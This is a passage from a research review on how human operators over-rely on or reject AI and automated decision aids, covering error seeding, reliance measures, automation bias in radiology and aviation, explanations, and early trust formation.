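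Several things seem to cause people to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one. Habit also matters in some tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how observers who repeatedly answer "nothing there" get quicker at giving that response, sometimes too quick. An operator who clicks "accept" 97 times in 100 could easily develop the same habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

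If the criterion is the main cause, that is fairly good news for trainers, because operators can still see the errors. It is worse news for assessors, because although a test with many errors may measure sensitivity quite well, operators use a different criterion during the test than in routine work.

How much the criterion shifts may depend on whether people get feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which the prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. Their explanation is that feedback shows people how rare the targets are. Many operators of decision aids never find out whether a particular output was right, so the effect could be weaker for them than in the 2005 experiments, but they would also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

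Rarity seems to matter for each type of target as well as for targets overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An aid that is wrong in 3% of cases may make one kind of error often and another only once in several thousand cases. An operator's average catch rate could then look good even if their catch rate for the rare error was very low.

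### What seeding in live work can and cannot fix

One way to address the prevalence problem is to seed errors at a low rate in operators' ordinary work instead of testing them in special sessions. The operator then faces the usual workload and interruptions and doesn't know when a test is coming. If an organisation seeds an error in one output in a hundred from an aid that is 97% accurate, the share of wrong outputs rises only from 3% to about 4%, so the operator's criterion for judging an output wrong should stay close to normal.

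Low-rate seeding is slow. A doctor who reads twenty scans a shift would need 310 shifts to see 62 seeded errors. Ten doctors could reach that number together in 31 shifts each, but the result would be a department average, and a department that averages 80% could include someone who catches only 40% of errors. Low-rate seeding therefore provides almost no information about each new operator in the first weeks after a short course, when the organisation most wants it. It is better suited to following a group over months, which a test on the last day of training can't do.

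Seeding at a higher rate can improve people's performance as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including having people work in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

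Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by spreading the extra targets through the task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and one group also received 50 scattered "probe" trials, which always contained a T and were followed by feedback on where it was. People found more of the ordinary targets when the task included probes, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with 81 people and two kinds of target, most of the probes contained the same kind, and the hit rate for that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

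That gain came from heavy seeding. Adding 50 probes to 25 ordinary targets tripled the number of targets, so a quarter of all trials contained one. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common, since people improved even when the probes came without feedback. A hospital that planted enough errors to raise its error rate from 3% to 4% shouldn't expect much of this benefit. If it seeded heavily and permanently, it could expect more, and the catch rate it measured would reflect its doctors' normal working conditions, but the doctors would spend a good part of the day rejecting planted errors.

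More seriously, the benefit depends on the type of error. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for a T or an O, and for some of them every probe contained the same letter. Their detection of that letter improved most, while their detection of the other letter didn't improve at all. In a follow-up, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common probe, which may explain the difference. The targets were simple letters, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied probes from a broad category such as weapons would help people find every kind of weapon.

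Seeding, or planting wrong outputs in a decision aid, tests operators only on the errors somebody thought to plant. A hospital that seeds missed bleeds on adult scans learns how often its doctors catch them, but little about what those doctors would do with a four-year-old's scan or a file that an attacker has altered. It could seed those cases too if it knew what the aid's failures on them looked like. But seeding can't give an operator evidence that her screen doesn't show, or knowledge she never acquired. Training operators on an aid's failures is separate from testing them, even when both use the same wrong outputs.

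Seeding is also not always the best use of staff time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases, or "catch trials", did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Using two readers does cost more. There is some evidence that seeding helps outside the laboratory, since Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with Threat Image Projection detected more threats than those at airports without it. The performance data from the US system are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much it helps or which settings work best.

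Live seeding also carries a risk that someone will act on the planted error. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting some doctors suspend drills that seem too dangerous and having managers time drills to avoid emergencies. They rule out live drills for nuclear command, and they allow drills for the military operators in their example only in a training environment. That is surely right, but it leaves a battle staff with the kind of test that the prevalence effect makes unreliable. A long exercise with few seeded errors would come closer to real conditions, and Hunter and colleagues propose making drills long enough to simulate sustained vigilance. Staff may also grow anxious about being tricked or start to distrust good advice. A rising false override rate would reveal that distrust, but only if the rate were recorded.

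### Measures of appropriate reliance

Catch and false override rates describe what happened to the aid's outputs. They don't show what the operator would have decided without the aid, which several researchers think a good measure should show.

Appropriate reliance usually means accepting an aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance more narrowly, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Suppose the aid misses a bleed too faint for any doctor to see. A doctor who agrees with the aid lowers her catch rate, and the patient's bleed is still missed. The narrower definition is fairer to her because it doesn't count this as over-reliance when she would have done no better alone.

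Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person was right before seeing the advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right, which gives eight possible patterns for each case. A doctor who starts out right, sees wrong advice and changes her mind shows "detrimental over-reliance". A doctor who starts out wrong, sees the same wrong advice and keeps her answer also ends up wrong, but the AI didn't cause her error. The catch rate counts these two failures the same way, although the first doctor needs more independence and the second needs more knowledge of the job.

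Campagner and colleagues use the patterns to work out when a person and an AI achieve synergy, meaning they are more accurate together than either is alone. Gaube and colleagues rank synergy as the most demanding of three ways oversight can be effective, above detecting errors and taking over when a system fails. The pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces, which in the joint accuracy formula means that (1 − p)c must be larger than pf. With a 97% accurate aid and an 80% catch rate, this gives the false override limit of about 2.5%. Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies and found a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI can wear down people's willingness to correct it.

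In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of reliance because it can point to the wrong problem. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, even though the individual cases may show that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person's results with a benchmark, the performance of an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best use of it. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person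 and the AI could add, and they use it as the unit for measuring losses.

Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, they calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and that score, and discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the real person's. The split resembles the one between criterion and sensitivity, but it measures each part by how much it lowers the person's score.

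Suppose a doctor and an aid disagree about 100 scans. The aid is right on 70 and the doctor on 30, and the scans contain enough evidence to settle every case. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on the 70 scans where it is right and gets all 100 right. Always following the aid gets 70 right. If the doctor also follows the aid 70 times but picks the occasions at random, she can expect to be right on 58, which is worse than if she had always deferred. She follows the aid as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so her reliance loss is zero. The whole loss is discrimination loss, and telling her to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, wouldn't address it.

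Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their opinions. Such a task can't show much about whether people and an AI work well together, even with many participants.

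The main practical drawback of Guo and colleagues' method is that it needs the person's own answer before she sees the aid's. In a study, participants can do every case twice. A hospital could ask its doctors for unaided readings of a small sample of scans, but a battle manager facing hundreds of machine-written plans an hour can't write her own version of each. The benchmark is also hard to estimate precisely when every case is different, and Guo and colleagues give an upper and a lower bound for it. For a short course, a plain catch rate and false override rate from a well-made seeded test would probably be more useful than a refined measure based on too few cases.

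Asking operators how much they trust the aid is much easier, but it measures trust rather than reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as behaviour, which trust influences along with other pressures such as saving time. A battle manager may distrust an aid and still approve its plan because time is short. They also point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, in which case accepting and rejecting are not the only options and an assessor has to decide what counts as catching an error.

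Researchers haven't settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) identifies 22 studies that measured it objectively, based on three different views of what the term means. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so we learn more from them about new recruits than about experienced battle managers and doctors.

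## How operators catch or miss ordinary model errors

A catch rate shows how many errors an operator let through, but not why she missed them. Suppose the head-scan aid marks a bleed that isn't there. To catch the error, the doctor has to look at the scan, notice that it doesn't fit the mark, trust her own reading over the aid's, and write a report that contradicts it. She can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which. More radiology training won't help a doctor who never looks at the scan, or one who sees the error but is afraid to overrule the software.

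Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the aid gives no warning of a problem, so the operator does nothing. In an error of commission, the aid gives wrong advice and the operator follows it.

### When the aid gives no warning

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator on a PC. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Their training consisted of spoken instructions and two five-minute practice runs.

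Each student saw 100 events in a little over an hour, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aided students had all the evidence they needed. Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as noticing the event, which makes both groups look slightly better than they were.

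Missing these events is not necessarily careless. Suppose the head-scan aid reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It misses 5 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 45 healthy patients, so it is right on 95% of scans. About a third of the 140 flagged scans are false alarms, so the doctor has good reason to check them closely. The 860 unflagged scans contain 5 bleeds, or one in 172. At twenty scans a shift, she would encounter one of these missed bleeds about every ten shifts. It would be reasonable for her to spend less time on the unflagged scans, but she would then be looking quickly for a rare target, which people tend to miss.

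Alberdi (2009) warns that talk of "over-reliance" can mislead people about such mistakes. Organisations that see the mistakes this way tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. In the example, the doctor's problem is that the aid gives her no way to tell the five scans with a missed bleed from the other 855. There may be nothing wrong with her attitude to the aid.

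Radiologists do seem to reason like this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read brain scans with a commercial AI aid that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

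Operators may also check well at first and then stop. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability had become much worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well regardless of the system's reliability.

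A ten-minute test of newly trained operators would probably have ended before the problem appeared. A longer test in which they only had to look for faults wouldn't have shown it either.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the one the automation seems to be handling. They may stop looking at the raw evidence, or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. On this account, a battle manager who knows that her aid makes mistakes could still miss them while talking to three pilots.

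### When the aid gives wrong advice

The aid in Skitka's experiment also gave six wrong instructions, such as telling students to respond to a gauge that was normal. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not, and the students still remembered this afterwards. They even underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. So a low opinion of the aid's reliability did not stop them from following its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

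Aided students handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for unaided students. Someone who did exactly what the aid said, and nothing else, would have handled 88 correctly. Aided students caught an average of 5.6, or 47%, of the aid's 12 mistakes (six silences and six wrong instructions). But they also mishandled about five of the 88 events on which the aid was right, so their own judgement added less than one correct response in 100.

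These were students with ten minutes' practice, but for *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator of a modern airliner. The cockpit computer reported an engine fire that the other instruments didn't confirm. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had a reminder of five other signs of an engine fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine.

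The pilots' decision to shut down a healthy engine could be defended as the safer mistake if they noticed the missing signs and chose deliberately, because a burning engine is dangerous and an airliner can fly without one of its engines. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were prone to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. Asking operators whether they check an aid may therefore be an unreliable way for an organisation to find out.

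Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link by analysing the data afterwards, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

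Skitka tested 144 more students on the same simulator, alone or in pairs, to see whether a second person would catch what the first missed. In the pairs, a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone and followed as many wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but had no effect on how many events they missed.

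The form of an aid's advice also affects how much harm its errors do. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended pairings. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended pairings than if it only organised information. When it was right only 60% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy in both forms. The aids in the Air Force's sprints proposed solutions, the form whose errors did more harm in the 80% condition.

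An aid can also change how much evidence people gather before they decide. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people do an online task in which they had to find the one hostile ship among six. The hostile ship either chased the participant's ship or copied its movements, so participants moved their ship and watched which one responded. Random moves made this hard, as they accounted for about a quarter of every ship's moves. Participants had three practice rounds, then eight rounds on their own, then 16 rounds with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move onwards.

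The aid was right 87% of the time. With it, people correctly identified the ship and its behaviour in 75% of rounds, up from about half without it. They also ended each round after about 16 moves instead of 20. People who made more moves were generally more accurate even when they had the aid, so stopping early probably made them less accurate. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, participants agreed with it 71% of the time. They therefore caught at most 29% of these errors, and some who rejected that ship may have chosen another wrong one.

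Laboratory studies rarely test the last step, acting, because participants face no consequences for disagreeing with the aid. A doctor who disagrees can face serious ones. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Another said that AI findings unsettle referring doctors, and that a radiologist who disagrees with a finding has to justify the disagreement. If a radiologist orders an extra scan for a finding she correctly doubts, her catch rate goes down even though she recognized the error.

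### What expertise adds

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which also guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

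| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but still misclassified over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was right, a radiologist could only be wrong by rejecting it, so the middle column shows that all three groups rejected good advice about a fifth of the time, with very little difference by experience. Inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they overrode right ones. They may have rejected a few more wrong suggestions but picked another wrong category, which the table would not show, but they don't seem to have been very good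 at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

These percentages may not apply in a hospital. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using a real one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The drop in accuracy also overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares mammograms with wrong advice to mammograms with right advice. Some inexperienced readers would have misread the same mammograms without any advice.

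Kim and colleagues avoided that last problem by having each radiologist read 20 brain scans both with and without a real AI aid, at least four weeks apart. In half the cases, the aid had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. The readers were three trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. The table shows what share of the falsely marked places each group rated as certainly clear of an aneurysm.

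| Radiologists | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The trainees also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places with the aid, compared with 9 without it. The neuroradiologists' ratings didn't change significantly. With three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could shift the result a lot.

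Experience protected radiologists fully in one study and only partly in the other, perhaps in part because the tasks required different kinds of judgement. BI-RADS is a graded scale, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion could easily move an expert from one to the next. Most of the false aneurysms were vessel loops or small natural widenings where a branch begins. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of these can identify the marked spot, and being able to explain the aid's mistake must make the aid much easier to overrule.

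A course on the tool can't give operators that ability. Expertise seems to help mainly with noticing a conflict and judging which side is right. It helps less when the operator doesn't look, which would explain how trained pilots could shut down an engine when only the computer indicated a fire.

Experienced air traffic staff have trouble with imperfect aids too. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but performed significantly worse on this task when the automation was imperfect. Their performance was slightly worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms, although this was only a marginal trend.

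Novices also gain the most when the aid is right. In the aneurysm study, the aid raised the share of real aneurysms that trainees found from 69% to 100% and cut their time per case from 228 seconds to 164. This is a fair argument for fast onboarding, because a missed aneurysm can kill and an unnecessary MRI scan usually doesn't. But Kim and colleagues chose their cases to include the aid's false findings, not aneurysms it had missed, so the study can't show what trainees do when the aid overlooks one. And because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, even a very accurate aid could produce more false findings than true ones in ordinary work, and each false finding could send a healthy patient for more tests.

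The aids of the 1990s were scripted alerts and the mammography AI was a pretence, so these experiments show how people respond to advice from a machine, regardless of how the machine works. Today's language models also give reasons in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* treats it as plausible that this makes people more willing to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies in the review tested the idea directly. In a 2025 trial, wrong advice from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic scores, even though they had taken a course on AI.

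### Whether explanations help

Explanations should help if operators follow wrong advice because they can't see how the aid reached it. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, calls for AI in safety-critical work to explain each recommendation in terms its users can understand. It also wants the system to show in real time how confident it is and how reliable its data are. HFES argues that people tend to start from an AI's recommendation, then look for evidence for or against it, so they need help seeing where it might be wrong.

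Patton and colleagues cite decent evidence, from two reviews and a meta-analysis, that teams of people and automation usually perform better when the automation gives its reasons. But a team can perform better without catching a larger share of the automation's errors. An explanation that persuades people to accept more advice will improve their results whenever the automation is better than they are, even if it also persuades them to accept more mistakes.

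In the hostile-ship experiment, half the participants saw a sentence under the map that gave the aid's reason, for example that Ship 2 had copied their own ship's movements in 13 of the previous 15 moves. They paused when it first appeared, presumably to read it, and ended up trusting the aid more than the other participants did, at 5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale. But they were no more accurate. When the aid was wrong, people with explanations followed it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people without them. That difference is well within chance, so it doesn't show that explanations made people worse at catching errors, but there is no sign that they helped.

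One likely reason is that the sentence contained no independent evidence. The aid highlighted Ship 2 because of those 13 moves, and repeating the count doesn't help anyone notice that Ship 5 has been creeping closer. Patton and colleagues suggest another reason, that people could already recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had drawn their attention to it. When people chose the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time.

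Doctors did no better in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study with 92 radiologists. They tended to follow the AI's suggestions about mammograms whether these were right or wrong. Varying how much explanatory information came with the suggestions did little to change that, and neither did encouraging radiologists, in a separate experiment, to take a positive, negative or mixed view of AI.

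Explanations can also increase agreement with wrong advice. The experiment with law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others. The study found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This seems unsurprising for such questions, because a wrong answer to a logic puzzle can come with a plausible argument that takes effort to refute.

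People can catch more of an AI's errors when an explanation makes its answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes and a simulated AI that said which exit could be reached. On hard mazes, people agreed with wrong answers less often when they had an easy-to-follow explanation. Checking these mazes from scratch took a lot of work, which the explanation reduced. People had less to gain from using explanations that were hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this to mean that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced their over-reliance.

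The Air Force aid that proposed an infrared-guided weapon under a cloudy sky could have explained that the weapon was available, in range and effective against the target. That explanation might have been true, and it would have given a hurried battle manager more reason to approve the plan. If the aid had listed "clear sky" among its assumptions, she could have checked the weather in a few seconds. But the developers would first have had to recognize that the plan depended on the weather, and developers who left cloud out of the aid's calculations might well leave it out of its explanations too.

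### When people reject good advice

Operators can also err by trusting themselves too much. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes automation bias among experts and mentions its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because an algorithm supplied it. In the mammography results, radiologists overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Algorithmic aversion could account for some of these overrides, but the radiologists may simply have disagreed with the suggestions.

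The hostile-ship experiment shows how rejecting good advice can hurt performance. In 100 rounds, the aid would be right in 87 and wrong in 13. Based on the published rates of agreement, participants would reject about 9 of the 87 right recommendations and about 4 of the 13 wrong ones. Even if they picked the hostile ship every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, they would find about 82 ships, compared with 87 if they always agreed with the aid. They both followed too much bad advice and rejected too much good advice because they were right only about half the time on their own.

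Warning these participants to be more sceptical would probably have made their results worse. If the warning led them to reject an extra tenth of all recommendations, without choosing any better which to reject, they would catch at most one or two more wrong answers in 100 rounds and lose almost 9 right ones, though they might recover some of those by luck.

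## How trust forms in the first hours of use

Operators who both follow an aid's bad advice and reject its good advice need to learn when to trust it more and when to trust it less. In the first hours of use, they have seen too few cases to learn this.

### What well-placed trust consists of

*Trust in automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour.

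Lee and See describe three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability, and it can fail through overtrust or distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who rates their trust at eight out of ten for an aid that is right 97% of the time, and at seven for one that is right 70% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust varies with the automation's function and the situation. A doctor might trust the head-scan aid to find large bleeds but not thin ones, and trust it less when the patient is a child.

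An operator can be well calibrated on average and still lack the other two properties. A general rise in trust, like the one in the Air Force's third sprint, is not evidence of resolution.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on what it has done, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A short session with an aid mostly gives operators evidence of what it has done.

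### What thirty correct outputs show

Suppose the doctor knows nothing about the aid's accuracy, so she treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then puts the chance that the next output is right at (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n correct outputs and no wrong ones. That chance is 50% before she starts, 92% after ten correct outputs and 97% after thirty. At twenty scans a shift, she reaches thirty in a shift and a half.

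An operator who has seen the aid give thirty correct answers in a row has good reason to trust it more, but the evidence is still thin. An aid that is wrong one time in ten would get thirty in a row right about 4% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, thirty correct answers therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 10%.

The run is much weaker evidence about rare cases. Suppose one scan in 100 comes from a child, and the doctor thinks the aid is equally likely to be right about every patient or right about every adult but wrong about every child. An aid that always fails on children would still produce thirty correct outputs in a row 74% of the time, because all thirty patients would usually be adults. So the run should raise her belief that the aid can handle children from 50% to only 57%. She would need 293 correct outputs in a row, or about 15 shifts, to reach 95%. But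 a single correct reading of a child's scan would rule out the possibility that the aid always fails on children.

If the doctor has only one overall impression of the aid, she will apply the 97% to a four-year-old's scan as well. Hearing from a colleague that the developers had used only adult scans would do more to make her trust specific than another week of correct outputs.

The scoring also depends on her finding out when the aid is wrong. If it is wrong on 10 of 100 scans and she notices only 5 of the errors, she will think it was right 95 times. All else being equal, the operators who miss the most errors will think they have the most reason to trust the aid.

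### When the aid fails early, late or not at all

People's trust changes less evenly than it does in the formula. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the cause and, once the student agreed, repaired it. The students had practised on two earlier days and could check a diagnosis by calling up the system's readings. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

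The researchers tracked trust over the longer sessions. Trust ratings were fairly high after practice and similar in both groups. They rose further among students whose aid kept working but dropped sharply among those who saw the early failure. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one mistake.

The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Students who had seen it looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept checking at this level as their trust recovered. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. An assessor who had only the trust ratings from late in the session would have thought the effect of the early failure was wearing off.

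A longer run of successes did not make students more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Among those who had seen no failure, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but these results do not support the idea that each further success makes people more careless.

Checking the readings was not always enough either. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a log of their clicks would have made them look careful. But four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the real flow was much lower.

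Other studies seem to disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that an error soon after people start using an algorithm substantially and persistently reduces their reliance on it, while a late error has a smaller, temporary effect. But Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found the lowest trust after late errors. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified, and asked them to imagine being military operators or social media moderators. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the start, at the end or at a random point. Average trust was 3.11 out of 5 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It fell to 2.72 when the error on the last image was serious, and the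 clearest drop was in the military scenario.

The two findings are compatible, because Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, just after the last image. People who had just seen a serious mistake had no chance to regain their trust, whereas *When Algorithms Err* looked at how reliance changed afterwards. Trust depended on the order of the cases, even though every AI that made an error was equally accurate. This is awkward for anyone running a short course, because an instructor could probably get better trust ratings by putting the aid's mistake in the first exercise. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well.

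### A little knowledge of AI

Operators also arrive with ideas about AI in general. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

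The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing an answer when the suggestion came from an AI. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Because random advice contradicts only about half of all first answers, a rate of 25% means that people changed their answer in roughly half of the disagreements.

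Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a modest background in AI know enough to feel that they understand it, but not enough to recognise its limits. Assurances about the particular system mattered less. Describing the AI as extensively tested and trained, instead of still in testing, raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

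A short course could plausibly move recruits from the bottom of this curve to its peak. The survey can't show that it would, because it compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, came closer by varying what people learned. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter using one that sometimes suggested faulty grammar or spelling. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it worked. Those who received the fuller explanation found the assistant easier to use but produced letters with more grammatical errors, although the researchers had expected the explanation to improve oversight.

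Other kinds of explanation can help. Rismani and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better than drivers who know only the controls at overriding it when it behaves unsafely. Knowing how a language model predicts text may help much less with spotting a misplaced comma.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, but they argue that fairly junior personnel would do this sort of aircraft identification and that there is no reason to expect them to perform differently. That seems doubtful once soldiers have learned to recognise aircraft. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are nearly guessing lose little by changing their answer. Respondents who did better in practice changed their answers less often, so trained soldiers might also change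 theirs less often.

Operators who are used to automation might also resist its advice less. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. The survey is more informative about recruits who are new to both the task and the aid. Even for them, it measures how willing people are to follow advice, not how often they catch wrong advice, because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

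### Feeling sure and being right

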